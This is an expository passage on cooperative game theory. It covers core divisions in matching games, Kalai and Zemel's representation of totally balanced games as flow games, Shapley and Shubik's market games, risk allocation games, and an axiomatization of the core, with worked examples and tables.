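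When every edge of a bipartite graph has value 1, some core divisions give each player either 0 or 1. The transpose of a totally unimodular matrix is totally unimodular, so the dual also has an optimal solution in whole numbers. This solution gives 1 to at least one end of every edge and 0 to the remaining players, so the players who receive 1 form a *vertex cover*. By strong duality, the largest matching and the smallest vertex cover have the same size, which is Kőnig's theorem. We therefore get a core division by giving 1 to each player in a smallest vertex cover and 0 to everyone else.

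For graphs with edge values of 1, Deng and colleagues show that these two kinds of division account for every non-empty core. When the core is non-empty, the players can be split into two groups. In the first, the largest matching has as many edges as the smallest vertex cover has players, and in the second, a matching includes everyone. Every edge between the groups ends at a player in the cover. If each player in the cover gets 1, the rest of the first group get 0 and everyone in the second group gets 1/2, then the two players on each edge get at least 1 in total. More generally, the core of a packing game is non-empty exactly when its linear program has a whole-number optimal solution.

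When a matching game has an empty core, duality still gives a division of v(N) in which every coalition receives at least 2/3 of its worth. At a corner of the fractional program, every edge has weight 0, 1/2 or 1, and the edges with weight 1/2 form disjoint odd cycles. On a cycle of 2k + 1 edges, the value of the fractional solution is half the total value of the edges. The cycle has 2k + 1 matchings of k edges, each leaving out a different vertex, and every edge belongs to k of them, so the best matching has at least k/(2k + 1) of the total value. This is at least 2/3 of the fractional value, and the bound is lowest for a triangle. Scaling down the optimal dual payoffs until they add up to v(N) therefore gives the required division. In a triangle whose edges each have value 1, each player receives 1/3, so each pair gets 2/3 instead of 1. Vazirani calls the set of such divisions the 2/3-approximate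 core.

### What a duality proof needs

The core can be non-empty even when a duality proof fails. In matching games, the core is empty whenever allowing fractional matchings raises the optimum, but this is not true of every market. In *Two Examples in a Market with Two Types of Indivisible Good*, Wako and Quint (2003) consider players who each start with a house and a car and want to end up with one of each. In their first example, the associated linear program has no optimal solution in whole numbers, yet the core is non-empty. In their second, a division in the core does not correspond to any optimal dual solution.

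A duality proof requires every coalition to have the same linear program except for the right-hand side, which depends on the coalition's resources. In Owen's proof, the payoffs to the members of S add up to the price of S's resources only because resources add up across players. The prices for N can also be used for S only because both coalitions have the same products and technology.

Daniel Granot extended Owen's model in 1986 to coalitions that hold more or less of a resource than their members hold separately. The proof still works if each resource is itself a totally balanced game, in which a coalition's worth is the amount it holds. A core division then gives each player a share of each resource, and players are paid for their shares at the dual prices. Every coalition receives payment for at least the resources it could hold alone, and the same argument applies to subgames. Technology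 can also vary if it only improves as coalitions grow. When a large coalition can make everything that a smaller one inside it can make, the dual for the large coalition includes all the constraints of the dual for the small one, so prices that satisfy the first also satisfy the second.

The argument fails if the technology worsens as a coalition grows. Suppose three players each own one unit of a single resource. A player alone earns nothing from it, a pair earns 1/2 per unit, and all three together get in one another's way and earn only 1/3 per unit. Each coalition's worth is the optimum of a simple linear program, with a dual price of 1/2 for a pair and 1/3 for the trio. At the trio's price, a pair would receive 2/3, less than the 1 it can earn by leaving. Each pair is worth 1, as is the trio, so this is the prize game again, and its core is empty. Any game with no negative worths can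 be written this way if each coalition may have its own linear program, so we cannot conclude anything about a game from the fact that every worth is the optimum of some linear program.

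## Flow games and minimums of additive games

A duality proof shows that every game arising from one particular way of earning money is totally balanced. In *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow*, Kalai and Zemel (1982) also proved a converse, that every totally balanced game with no negative worths arises from a network of pipes. The most each coalition can send from one end of the network to the other is exactly its worth. To build the network, they wrote the game as a minimum of additive games and turned each additive game into one section.

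### Every totally balanced game is a minimum

**Theorem (Kalai and Zemel).** A game v is totally balanced exactly when there is a finite list of additive games such that each coalition's worth in v is its smallest worth among the games in the list.

Let p(k,i) be player i's value in the k-th additive game, and let p(k,S) be the sum of these values over the members of S. The condition is that, for every coalition S, v(S) equals the smallest p(k,S) over all k.

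Suppose v is such a minimum, and take any non-empty coalition R. Some additive game k attains the minimum at R, so p(k,R) = v(R). Giving each member i of R the amount p(k,i) distributes exactly v(R). Each coalition S inside R receives p(k,S), which is at least v(S) because v(S) is the minimum of the additive games' values at S. The subgame on R therefore has a core division.

Conversely, suppose v is totally balanced. Let M be the largest worth in v minus the smallest, counting v(∅) = 0. For each non-empty coalition R, choose a core division of the subgame on R. Then define an additive game that gives each member of R their payoff in this division and gives each outsider the number M. Compare this additive game with v:

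- At R itself, the two are equal.
- At a coalition inside R, the additive game is at least v, because the payoffs come from the core.
- At a coalition S with at least one outsider, the additive game is at least v(S ∩ R) + M, which is at least v(S) by the choice of M.

So none of these additive games falls below v anywhere, and the one for R equals v at R. Their minimum is v.

The proof works for worths of any sign. The minimum of two totally balanced games on the same players is also totally balanced, because we can join their two lists of additive games. The maximum of totally balanced games need not be totally balanced. For each pair among three players, take the game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains that pair and 0 otherwise. All three games are totally balanced, but their maximum is the prize game, whose core is empty.

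For the three-player game in which single players are worth 0, pairs 2 and the trio 3, the recipe gives seven additive games, one per coalition, but four are enough: (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). No shorter list works. Any list must include (1, 1, 1), because the additive game that attains the minimum at the trio is a core division and this is the only one. The list also needs, for each player, an additive game that gives that player 0. These must be three different games, because a game that gave 0 to two players would make their pair worth at most 0 instead of 2.

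### Flow games and cuts

A *flow network* consists of points, including a source s and a sink t, joined by one-way arcs. Each arc has a non-negative number called its *capacity*. A *flow* assigns each arc an amount between 0 and its capacity, such that the amount entering each point other than s and t equals the amount leaving it. The *value* of the flow is the amount leaving s minus the amount entering it.

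In a *flow game*, every arc belongs to a player, and v(S) is the maximum value of a flow that uses only arcs owned by members of the coalition S. An arc might represent a pipe, a data link or one stage of a production process. Kroupa and Votroubek's *Flow Games* allows a player to own several arcs, and the converse theorem depends on this.

A *cut* is a set X of points that contains s but not t, and its capacity is the total capacity of the arcs leading out of X.

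**Max-flow min-cut theorem (Ford and Fulkerson).** The greatest value of a flow equals the smallest capacity of a cut.

For any flow and any cut X, the amount entering each point of X other than s equals the amount leaving it. The value of the flow is therefore the amount leaving X minus the amount entering X, which is at most the capacity of X.

Take a maximum flow. Let X consist of s and every point to which we could send more from s, where each step uses spare capacity on an arc or cancels some of the flow on an arc that runs the opposite way. The sink is not in X, because otherwise we could increase the flow. Every arc leaving X is full and every arc entering X is empty, because otherwise X would also contain the point at the arc's other end. The value of the flow therefore equals the capacity of X.

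To apply the theorem to a coalition S, we delete the arcs owned by all other players. The points stay the same, so the possible cuts stay the same. The capacity of a cut X is now the sum, over the members of S, of the capacity of each member's arcs leaving X. For a fixed X, this sum defines an additive game. By the theorem, the worth v(S) is the smallest of these sums, so a flow game is a minimum of additive games, one for each cut, and is therefore totally balanced.

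A minimum cut of the whole network also gives a core division directly, in which each player receives the total capacity of their arcs leaving the source side of the cut. For the subgame on R, a minimum cut of the network containing only R's arcs gives a core division in the same way.

### A network for every non-negative totally balanced game

**Theorem (Kalai and Zemel).** Every totally balanced game with no negative worths is a flow game.

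A nonnegative game v that is the minimum of m additive games is the flow game of a network with m blocks in a row between s and t. In block k, each player i has one arc, whose capacity p(k,i) is the value of i in the kth additive game. The arcs of a block run in parallel from one point to the next. Their capacities are nonnegative because p(k,i) ≥ v(i) ≥ 0. A coalition S can send at most p(k,S) through block k, and its flow must pass through every block. The maximum flow is therefore the smallest p(k,S), which is v(S).

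For the three-player game, the four additive games give these blocks:

| Block | a's capacity | b's capacity | c's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without the three arcs of capacity 0, the network has five points and nine arcs. The coalitions can send the following amounts:

| Coalition | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Greatest flow |
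|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ab | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ac | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| bc | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| abc | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Player a cannot send flow through block 4 without help, because only b and c have usable arcs there. If block 4 were removed, a could send 1 unit alone, and if block 1 were removed instead, the trio could send 4 units. The network also has cuts that combine arcs from several blocks, but each contains at least one whole block, so its capacity is at least that of the block.

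Each player owns three usable arcs here, and no network with one arc per player would produce this game. In such a network, the arcs of a and b would have to form a route, because these players can send flow together but not alone. Say a's arc runs from s to a middle point and b's runs from there to t. For a and c to send flow, c's arc must also run from the middle point to t. But then b and c have no route, although their worth is 2.

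Deng and colleagues describe flow games as having one arc per player, then state that every non-negative totally balanced game is a flow game, which is false under that definition. *On the Core and f-Nucleolus of Flow Games* (Kern and Paulusma, 2009) also gives each player exactly one arc, so it studies a smaller class.

Every totally balanced game is a flow game minus an additive game. A flow game has no negative worths, because a coalition can always send nothing, but a totally balanced game can have them. Suppose each player gets a fixed bonus large enough to make their worth alone at least 0, and each coalition's worth rises by the sum of its members' bonuses. Core divisions shift by the same bonuses, so the new game is also totally balanced. Since merging disjoint coalitions never lowers their total worth, no coalition in the new game has a negative worth. The new game is therefore a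 flow game, and subtracting the bonuses gives the original game.

Kroupa and Votroubek also list monotonicity among the properties of flow games, meaning that a coalition's worth never falls when it gains members. This needs no extra assumption, because it follows from superadditivity when no worth is negative: if S ⊆ T, then v(T) ≥ v(S) + v(T∖S) ≥ v(S).

### Arcs without an owner

*On the Approximate Core and Nucleon of Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies networks in which every coalition may use certain arcs for free, such as the public roads in a network that also has private toll roads. For a coalition S, the capacity of a cut is now a sum over S's members plus a constant, the capacity of the public arcs leaving the cut. Because of this constant, the cut no longer defines an additive game.

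Suppose players a and b each own an arc of capacity 1 from s to the same middle point, and a public arc of capacity 1 leads from there to t. Each player can send 1 unit alone, but together they can send only 1, so the core is empty.

Liu and colleagues study flow games in which every arc has capacity 1, each player owns one arc, and every route from s to t includes at least one owned arc. Let m be the smallest number of arcs leaving any cut, and let q be the smallest number leaving a cut whose outgoing arcs all have owners. The core is non-empty exactly when m = q.

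If m = q, giving 1 to each owner of an arc leaving such a cut divides v(N) = m. Every unit a coalition sends must cross the cut on one of its own arcs, so the coalition receives at least its worth.

If q is larger than m, a version of Menger's theorem on disjoint paths gives q routes that share no owned arc. The owners along each route can send 1 unit using their own arcs and the public arcs. A core division would have to give these q groups at least q in total, but only m is available.

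When the core is empty, multiplying the payments on the owned cut by m/q gives a division of v(N) in which each coalition receives at least m/q of its worth. The q routes also show that no division can guarantee every coalition a larger fraction. In the example with a and b, each player receives 1/2.

With public arcs, a flow game can have a non-empty core even though one of its subgames has an empty core. Suppose a third player, c, owns a second arc of capacity 1 from the middle point to t. The three players can send 2 units, and (1, 1, 0) is in the core. The subgame with only a and b is the earlier game, whose core is empty.

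Public arcs with unlimited capacity do not prevent a minimum cut from giving a core division, as long as some cut has finite capacity, because no such arc leaves a minimum cut. For example, the matching game on a bipartite graph with all edge values 1 is a flow game with such arcs. Each seller owns an arc of capacity 1 from s, each buyer owns an arc of capacity 1 to t, and an unlimited public arc leads from each seller to each possible partner. Because the owned arcs have whole-number capacities, some maximum flow has a whole number of units on every arc, so the maximum flow equals the size of the largest matching. A cut has finite capacity only if, for every edge in the graph, the arc owned by that edge's seller or buyer leaves the cut. The minimum cuts therefore correspond to the smallest vertex covers and give the core divisions that come from Kőnig's theorem.

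### How large the network has to be

The recipe uses one additive game per non-empty coalition, so a game with n players needs up to 2^n − 1 blocks of n arcs each. For ten players, that is 1,023 blocks and 10,230 arcs.

Most totally balanced games with n players can be written only as the minimum of exponentially many additive games, though some need far fewer. A list of m additive games contains mn numbers, so the minimums of such lists form a set of dimension at most mn. The totally balanced games form a set of dimension 2^n − 1, since Kroupa and Studený show that their cone is full-dimensional. This also follows from the game in which a coalition of k players is worth k². If each member of a coalition R receives the size of R, the total equals R's worth, and every smaller coalition inside R gets more than its worth. The game therefore stays totally balanced when all the worths change slightly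 and independently.

Almost every totally balanced game with n players therefore needs at least (2^n − 1)/n additive games, or at least 103 for ten players and about 36 million for thirty.

A small network that is not a row of blocks can represent a very long list of additive games, because a network with r points besides s and t has 2^r cuts. There is still a limit on how few arcs a network can use. For a fixed number of arcs, there are finitely many ways to connect them and assign owners, and each way leaves only the capacities free, one per arc. A game with n players has 2^n − 1 values, so almost every non-negative totally balanced game needs at least 2^n − 1 arcs in any flow network. The row of blocks uses at most n times as many.

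So the representation theorem does not provide a fast algorithm. Its construction starts by choosing a core division for every subgame, so anyone able to carry it out has already solved the problem. Deng and colleagues' warning about the computation needed to convert a game into a linear production game applies equally to flow networks.

### Finding and testing core divisions

A core division is easier to find when the problem is given as a network, as with a pipeline or a data link. A minimum cut then gives one, and standard algorithms find such a cut in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

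Testing whether a proposed division is in the core is much harder. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2002), in *On computational complexity of membership test in flow games*, proved that deciding whether a given division lies outside the core is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. A single flow computation can confirm that a coalition is underpaid, which proves that the division is outside the core, but there may be exponentially many coalitions to search. The difficulty comes from arcs that a coalition uses only in part, because the owner's whole payment counts towards what the coalition receives, however little of the arc's capacity it uses.

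A game from Kroupa and Votroubek's notes shows the effect of partly used arcs. Their network has eleven arcs and three players. Player 1 can send 2 units with either player 2 or player 3, all three can send 4, and every other coalition can send nothing. A network with only three arcs produces the same game. In it, player 1's arc of capacity 4 is followed by two parallel arcs of capacity 2, one owned by player 2 and the other by player 3. In the core, players 2 and 3 can each receive anything from 0 to 2, and player 1 takes the rest. The core is therefore a square when we plot the payoffs of players 2 and 3. The minimum cuts of the three-arc network give only two of its corners, (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2), whose weighted averages form a diagonal.

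The diagonal is the Owen set, the set of divisions that come from optimal dual prices. In Vazirani's form of the dual, each arc has a length, every route from s to t must have a total length of at least 1, and an arc's owner receives its capacity times its length. The division (1, 2, 1) is in the core but not on the diagonal. It would require lengths of 1/4, 1 and 1/2, so the route through the arcs of players 1 and 3 would have a length of only 3/4. These two players still receive their worth of 2, because player 1's share counts the full capacity of an arc they only half use.

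To test whether an allocation is in the Owen set, we can therefore check that the payoffs are non-negative and add up to v(N), divide each arc's payoff by its capacity, and compute the shortest route. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* proves that this test takes polynomial time. As with linear production, the Owen set depends on how the game is described. If we add two blocks in series with capacities (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), no coalition's worth changes, but the minimum cuts now give all four corners of the square, so the Owen set is the whole core.

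Partly used arcs are not a problem when every arc has capacity 1 and a different owner, because a coalition that can send k units then contains k routes with no arc in common. A non-negative division of v(N) is therefore in the core exactly when it gives the arc owners on every route from s to t at least 1 in total. A shortest-route computation can check this condition. Fang, Fleischer and colleagues (2010) recall in *Algorithms for core stability, core largeness, exactness, and extendability of flow games* that the core in this case consists of the weighted averages of the minimum-cut divisions.

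To prove this, take a core division and treat each arc's payment as its length. Let d(u) be the distance from s to the point u, or 1 if the distance is greater than 1 or no route exists. For each number r with 0 < r ≤ 1, the points with d(u) < r form a cut, because d(s) = 0 and d(t) = 1. An arc from u to w leaves this cut only when r is greater than d(u) and at most d(w), and this range is no wider than the arc's payment. For each r, pay 1 to each arc leaving the cut, then average these payments over all r. No arc receives more on average than in the core division. But every cut has at least v(N) arcs leaving it, and the core payments add up to v(N), so the average payments equal the core payments and the average uses only minimum cuts.

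A core division need not be fair. If n arcs of capacity 1 form a single route, the core allows one owner to take the whole unit, although each could receive 1/n. *Equitable Core Imputations* proves that in general networks, finding a core division that maximises the smallest payoff is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem). Within the Owen set, a polynomial-time algorithm maximises the smallest payoff, then the next smallest, and so on.

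The *nucleolus* is the core division that applies this rule to the coalitions' surpluses, where a coalition's surplus is the amount it receives beyond its worth. Kern and Paulusma show that computing the nucleolus of a general flow game is NP-hard. When all capacities are 1, they describe the core with a polynomial number of constraints and compute the nucleolus in polynomial time.

These hardness results concern networks with many owners. Kroupa and Votroubek give an example with 777 points and 1,241 arcs but only nine players, so testing any division of its worth takes at most 511 flow computations, one for each non-empty coalition.

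## Markets and risk sharing that produce exactly these games

Shapley and Shubik arrived at totally balanced games by asking which games can arise when people trade goods and pay one another in money. They did this more than a decade before Kalai and Zemel's work on networks. Economists who study financial risk later arrived at the same class in a different way.

### Markets with money

In Shapley and Shubik's model, a *market* has finitely many traders and finitely many perfectly divisible goods. Trader i starts with a bundle a(i), which lists a non-negative amount of each good, and values a bundle x at u(i,x), measured in money. This utility function must be continuous and *concave*, meaning that an average of several bundles is worth at least the average of their values. Holding x together with an amount m of money is worth u(i,x) + m to the trader.

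A coalition S may redistribute its own goods among its members in any way. Its worth v(S) is the greatest possible sum of the members' utilities u(i,x(i)), where the new bundles x(i) add up to the coalition's original goods. Payments between members cancel out of this sum. A *market game* is any game that arises in this way. Utilities can be negative and can fall as a trader receives more of a good, so market games, unlike flow games, can have negative worths.

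**Theorem (Shapley and Shubik).** A game is a market game exactly when it is totally balanced.

### Averaging the trades of a balanced collection

Take a market game, a non-empty coalition R, and a balanced collection on R with weights λ(S). For each coalition S in the collection, let y(S,i) be the bundle that member i holds after a best redistribution within S. Now give each member i of R the bundle

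z(i) = the sum of λ(S)y(S,i) over the coalitions S in the collection that contain i.

R has enough goods to do this. For each S, the bundles y(S,i) add up to the original goods of S, so the bundles z(i) add up to the sum over all S of λ(S) times the goods of S. Each trader's original bundle appears in that sum with a total weight of 1, so the sum equals the goods of R.

The weights of the coalitions containing i add up to 1, so z(i) is a weighted average of the bundles y(S,i). By concavity, u(i,z(i)) is at least the sum of λ(S)u(i,y(S,i)) over these coalitions. Adding these inequalities over all members of R shows that the bundles z(i) give R a total utility of at least the weighted worth of the collection. R can achieve this total, so v(R) is at least the weighted worth of every balanced collection on R, and the game is totally balanced.

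The argument fails without concavity. Suppose three traders own one unit each of a single good. For each of them, the first unit is worth nothing, the second adds value steadily up to a total of 1, and any further amount adds nothing. A pair can give both its units to one member and earn 1. The trio has three units but still earns only 1, so this is the prize game, whose core is empty. If each pair operates half the time and its members receive both units equally often, each trader gets one unit on average and an average value of 1/2, but holding exactly one unit is worth 0.

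Prices give a second proof that the core is non-empty, by producing a division in it. Let b(i) be trader i's bundle in a best redistribution for all traders. If the traders own some of every good, concavity guarantees that there are prices at which b(i) maximises trader i's utility minus net spending. Let that maximum be trader i's payoff. When S redistributes its own goods, its members' net spending adds up to zero, so their payoffs add up to at least v(S). Economists call these payoffs *competitive*.

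### The direct market

For the converse, Shapley and Shubik turned a game into a market in which each trader owns one unit of a personal good, such as a day of their own time. They credit the essential idea to David Cantor and Michael Maschler. *Market games and clubs* (Wooders, 2008) compares this market to a labour market.

All traders share one utility function. A bundle x contains an amount x(i) of each player i's time, and u(x) is the most that this time can earn in coalitions:

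maximise the sum of y(S)v(S) over numbers y(S) ≥ 0 such that, for each player i, the numbers y(S) of the coalitions containing i add up to x(i).

This function is continuous. Multiplying a bundle by any positive factor multiplies its value by the same factor. Also, u(x) + u(x′) ≤ u(x + x′), because the owner of both bundles can carry out both schedules. The last two properties make u concave, so this *direct market* meets the definition.

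Splitting a bundle between several people never raises its total value, so the members of a coalition R can achieve their highest total value by giving all their time to one member. That member then holds one unit of each member's time and none of anyone else's, so the highest value of a schedule is the greatest weighted worth of a balanced collection on R, which is the cover of v at R. A totally balanced game equals its cover, so its direct market gives every coalition the same worth as the game does, which completes the proof.

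The direct market gives another way to derive Kalai and Zemel's minimum of additive games. By linear programming duality, u(x) is the lowest total price of the bundle x over all prices that give every coalition at least its worth. This minimum is always reached at one of the finitely many corners of the region of such prices. For the game in which single players are worth 0, pairs 2 and the trio 3, the corners are (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), which are the four additive games used as blocks in its flow network.

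### The cover of three-player majority

If v is not totally balanced, its direct market generates the totally balanced cover of v rather than v itself. The two games differ, for example, in the three-player prize game, where any majority can take the prize.

A pair has only two ways to divide its members' time between coalitions without mixing them: it can work together and earn 1, or apart and earn 0. Mixing the two earns something in between, so pairs stay at 1, and single players stay at 0. The trio can earn 3/2 by running each pair half-time, as before, but no more, because a pair earns 1/2 per day of its members' time, the trio working as one earns 1/3 and single players earn nothing, and there are only three days to use. The cover is therefore:

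| | Majority game | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | 0 | 0 |
| Pair | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 3/2 |

The majority game has an empty core, and the core of its cover contains only (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The cover raises the value of the whole group by 1/2, which is also the smallest subsidy to that group that would make the core of the original game non-empty.

The utility function contains more than these numbers. It is

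u(x) = the smallest of ½(x(a) + x(b) + x(c)), x(a) + x(b), x(a) + x(c) and x(b) + x(c).

For example, if c can work for only half a day, the three earn 5/4 by running ab for three quarters of a day and ac and bc for one quarter each. No coalition in the game corresponds to this bundle of working time.

### A market with no stable set

The equivalence means that trade places no restriction on coalitions' worths beyond total balancedness, so any unusual property of a totally balanced game also occurs in some market. Shapley and Shubik were particularly interested in Lucas's ten-player game, which has no stable set.

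Stable sets are defined using the divisions of v(N) that give each player at least what they can earn alone. One such division *dominates* another if there is a coalition S whose members all receive more in the first division, and whose payoffs in it add up to at most v(S). A *stable set* is a set of these divisions in which none dominates another, and each division outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it.

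A balanced game v and its cover have the same stable sets because they have the same divisions and the same dominations between them. The divisions are the same because the total and the worths of single players are the same in both games. Raising worths can't remove a domination, so every domination in v also holds in the cover. Conversely, suppose that x dominates y in the cover through a coalition R. Then every member of R prefers x to y, and x(R) is at most the cover's worth at R. If every coalition S inside R had x(S) > v(S), the weighted sum over a best balanced collection on R would show that x(R) exceeds that worth, a contradiction. So some S inside R has x(S) ≤ v(S), and since its members all prefer x to y, x dominates y through S in v.

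Lucas's game has a non-empty core, so its direct market, which has ten traders and ten personal goods, has no stable set. Shapley and Shubik also describe it as an economy in which 18 production processes turn ten raw materials into a single consumer good. The traders' preferences are continuous, concave and identical, with nothing to suggest that a stable set is missing.

### Many markets for one game

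The direct market is artificial, and real traders could generate the same worths in quite different ways. In *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1975) compared what players earn at market prices to show how much the underlying markets can differ.

In a direct market, every core division is competitive. Let the core payoffs x(i) be the prices of the players' time. A coalition S that works for time y(S) earns y(S)v(S), which is at most y(S)x(S), the cost of its members' time. So no bundle of time is worth more than it costs. The bundle of everyone's time is worth exactly what it costs, because x(N) = v(N). Each trader can therefore buy a share of that bundle, break even, and be left with x(i), the price of their own time.

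For any point of the core, some other market for the same game has that point as its only competitive division. For example, suppose two players earn 1 together and nothing alone. With s units of a's time and t units of b's, the utility in the direct market is the smaller of s and t, and every split of the 1 is competitive. Replacing this utility with the smallest of 2s, 2t and 0.9s + 0.1t leaves the game unchanged, because a single player still earns 0 and the two together still earn 1. Near one unit of each player's time, the new utility is 0.9s + 0.1t, so the prices must be 0.9 and 0.1, and the only competitive division gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b.

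If b worked half a day, the direct market would produce 0.5 and the other market 0.95. The game doesn't show this difference because it includes only what each coalition earns when its members take part fully. Shapley and Shubik conclude that the core is "a rather blunt solution concept". Proving that a game is totally balanced therefore shows that some market produces its worths, but does not identify the goods that people trade, their preferences or the prices they would pay.

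The direct market uses one good per player, besides money, but Hart (1982) proved in *The Number of Commodities Required to Represent a Market Game* that n − 1 goods are enough to represent any market game with n players. Some games need that many, including the one in which all n players together earn 1 and every smaller coalition earns nothing.

### People who cannot divide their time

The cover of the majority game relies on each player working half-time in two pairs. *On a market for coalitions with indivisible agents and lotteries* (Garratt and Qin, 1997) studies markets in which each player must belong entirely to one coalition, although a group may draw lots to decide how it splits up. These direct lottery markets generate exactly the superadditive games, in which merging disjoint coalitions never lowers their total worth.

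The class of superadditive games is larger than the class of totally balanced games and includes the three-player majority game. When two players form a pair, the third is alone, so every outcome of a lottery earns at most 1, less than the 3/2 that the three pairs would earn if each worked half-time. The choice between total balancedness and superadditivity therefore depends on whether people in the situation being modelled can divide their participation.

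Indivisibility matters less when there are enough goods. *Market games with a continuum of indivisible commodities* (1986) shows that markets with a continuum of such goods produce exactly the totally balanced games, presumably because traders can split the goods in almost any proportion.

Large numbers of people can have a similar effect. Wooders surveys results in which economies with clubs, indivisible goods or other departures from concavity come close to ordinary markets as they grow, provided that small groups can capture almost all the gains from cooperation. For example, if any two people can form a pair worth 1, then three people have a total of 1 and a cover of 3/2, while 1,001 people have a total of 500 and a cover of 500.5. The gap is 1/2 in both cases, but it is negligible per person in the larger group.

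### Dividing risk

A bank holds cash against losses in its portfolios. The portfolios usually need less cash together than separately, because their losses do not all come at once, and the bank has to decide how much of the combined requirement to charge to each. In 2001, Michel Denault modeled this problem as a cooperative game with the portfolios as players and proved that its core is non-empty.

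Suppose there are finitely many possible scenarios, and let X(S) be the list of combined profits of the portfolios in S, one number per scenario. A *risk measure* ρ gives the amount of cash that makes such a list acceptable to a regulator. It is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions, which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999:

- If Y pays at least as much as X in every scenario, then ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X).
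- Combining positions never adds risk: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Scaling a position scales its risk: ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for every h ≥ 0.
- Adding a certain amount of cash lowers the risk by that amount, ignoring interest.

The worth of a coalition in the *risk allocation game* is v(S) = −ρ(X(S)), so less risk means a higher worth.

Csóka, Herings and Kóczy (2007) proved in *Stable allocations of risk* that the risk allocation games are exactly the totally balanced games. The two conditions on combining and scaling are enough to show that every risk allocation game is totally balanced. For a balanced collection on R, the positions λ(S)X(S) add up to X(R), since each portfolio appears with a total weight of 1. By the two conditions, the risk of X(R) is then at most the sum of λ(S)ρ(X(S)). Reversing the signs gives the inequality for total balancedness.

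For the other direction, Csóka and colleagues use the strictest coherent measure, the loss in the worst scenario. A coalition's worth is then its lowest combined profit in any scenario. Within one scenario, profits add up across portfolios, so each scenario is an additive game and v is the minimum of these games. Every totally balanced game is a minimum of additive games, so we can obtain it by using those additive games as the scenarios.

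Their recipe has one scenario for every coalition, so seven for three portfolios. In their worked example, five of the seven are enough:

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 11 | 6 | 1 | −4 | 17 | 7 |
| B | −2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| C | −8 | 11 | 2 | 3 | −6 | 13 | 5 |
| D | −2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| E | −8 | 4 | 3 | −4 | −5 | 7 | −1 |
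| Worst case | −10 | 3 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 2 | −1 |

The last row gives the game. The portfolios need 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 in cash if held separately, but only 1 if held together. The −3 is a surplus that portfolio 2 could release. Scenario E is the worst for the bank as a whole, and the portfolios' profits and losses in that scenario give a core division, in which the bank charges 8 to portfolio 1 and credits 4 to portfolio 2 and 3 to portfolio 3.

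Other coherent measures add no new games. *Expected shortfall*, for example, averages the losses in the k worst of several equally likely scenarios. A coalition's worth is then its lowest average profit over any k of these scenarios, and the average over each fixed set of k is again an additive game.

The class becomes smaller if the bank's total profit is the same in every scenario, so that only its distribution among the portfolios is uncertain. Csóka and colleagues show that this condition produces precisely the *exact* games, in which every coalition S receives only v(S) in some core division. Under the worst-case measure, the portfolios' profits in each scenario now add up to v(N) and form a core division, and S receives exactly v(S) in its worst scenario. A regulator can therefore deny any chosen group of portfolios all the benefits of diversification without leaving the core.

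*Risk Allocation under Liquidity Constraints* (Csóka and Herings, 2014) considers firms that may have to sell assets at a loss to keep enough cash available. With a suitable definition of a coalition's worth, the resulting games are again exactly the totally balanced ones.

Insurers and governments can also pass losses to one another. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) let each member of a pool use a different risk measure and define a coalition's worth as the most it can save by redistributing its losses. They prove that the game is totally balanced if every member's measure is convex and adding a guaranteed amount of cash to a position changes the measure by exactly that amount. Convexity means that the risk of an average of positions is at most the average of their risks. The market proof therefore works here too, with losses in place of goods,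 because averaging the redistributions of a balanced collection gives a redistribution with no higher total risk.

A converse to their theorem follows from the result of Csóka and colleagues. If all members use the same coherent risk measure, redistributing losses cannot lower their combined risk below that of the pooled loss, and giving the whole loss to one member achieves this minimum. The saving is then a risk allocation game plus an additive game that brings the worth of each single-player coalition to 0. So these pools can generate every totally balanced game in which single-player coalitions are worth 0.

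### Axioms that single out the core

Peleg (1989), in *An Axiomatization of the Core of Market Games*, studied rules for dividing the worth of a market game. Such a rule assigns to each totally balanced game a set of payoff lists, each totalling at most v(N). The core is the only such rule that satisfies the paper's five axioms.

Two of the axioms use a *reduced game*. Suppose the players have agreed on payoffs x, and all but the members of S leave with theirs. Together, the members of S can divide what remains, v(N) − x(N∖S). A smaller coalition T inside S may hire any group Q of the departed players at their agreed payoffs, so its worth is the greatest value of v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q). The axioms are:

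- *Non-emptiness*: the rule gives at least one payoff list for every game.
- *Individual rationality*: no player receives less than they can earn alone.
- *Superadditivity*: if the rule allows x in game v and y in game w, it allows x + y in the game v + w.
- *Weak reduced game property*: if the rule allows x, it also allows the same payoffs in every reduced game with one or two players, and these reduced games are totally balanced.
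- *Converse reduced game property*: if x divides v(N) and the rule allows the payoffs of every pair in that pair's reduced game, it allows x.

The core satisfies the last axiom. Any coalition T smaller than N has a member i and an outsider j. In the reduced game on i and j, player i can cooperate with the rest of T by giving them their payoffs under x, so i's own payoff must be at least v(T) minus theirs. Therefore x(T) ≥ v(T).

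The proof that no other rule works had a gap. In a 1993 correction, Peleg added a sixth axiom, a weak form of symmetry between players. Sudhölter and Peleg (2002), in *A Note on an Axiomatization of the Core of Market Games*, showed that the original five axioms are enough if there are at least four potential players.

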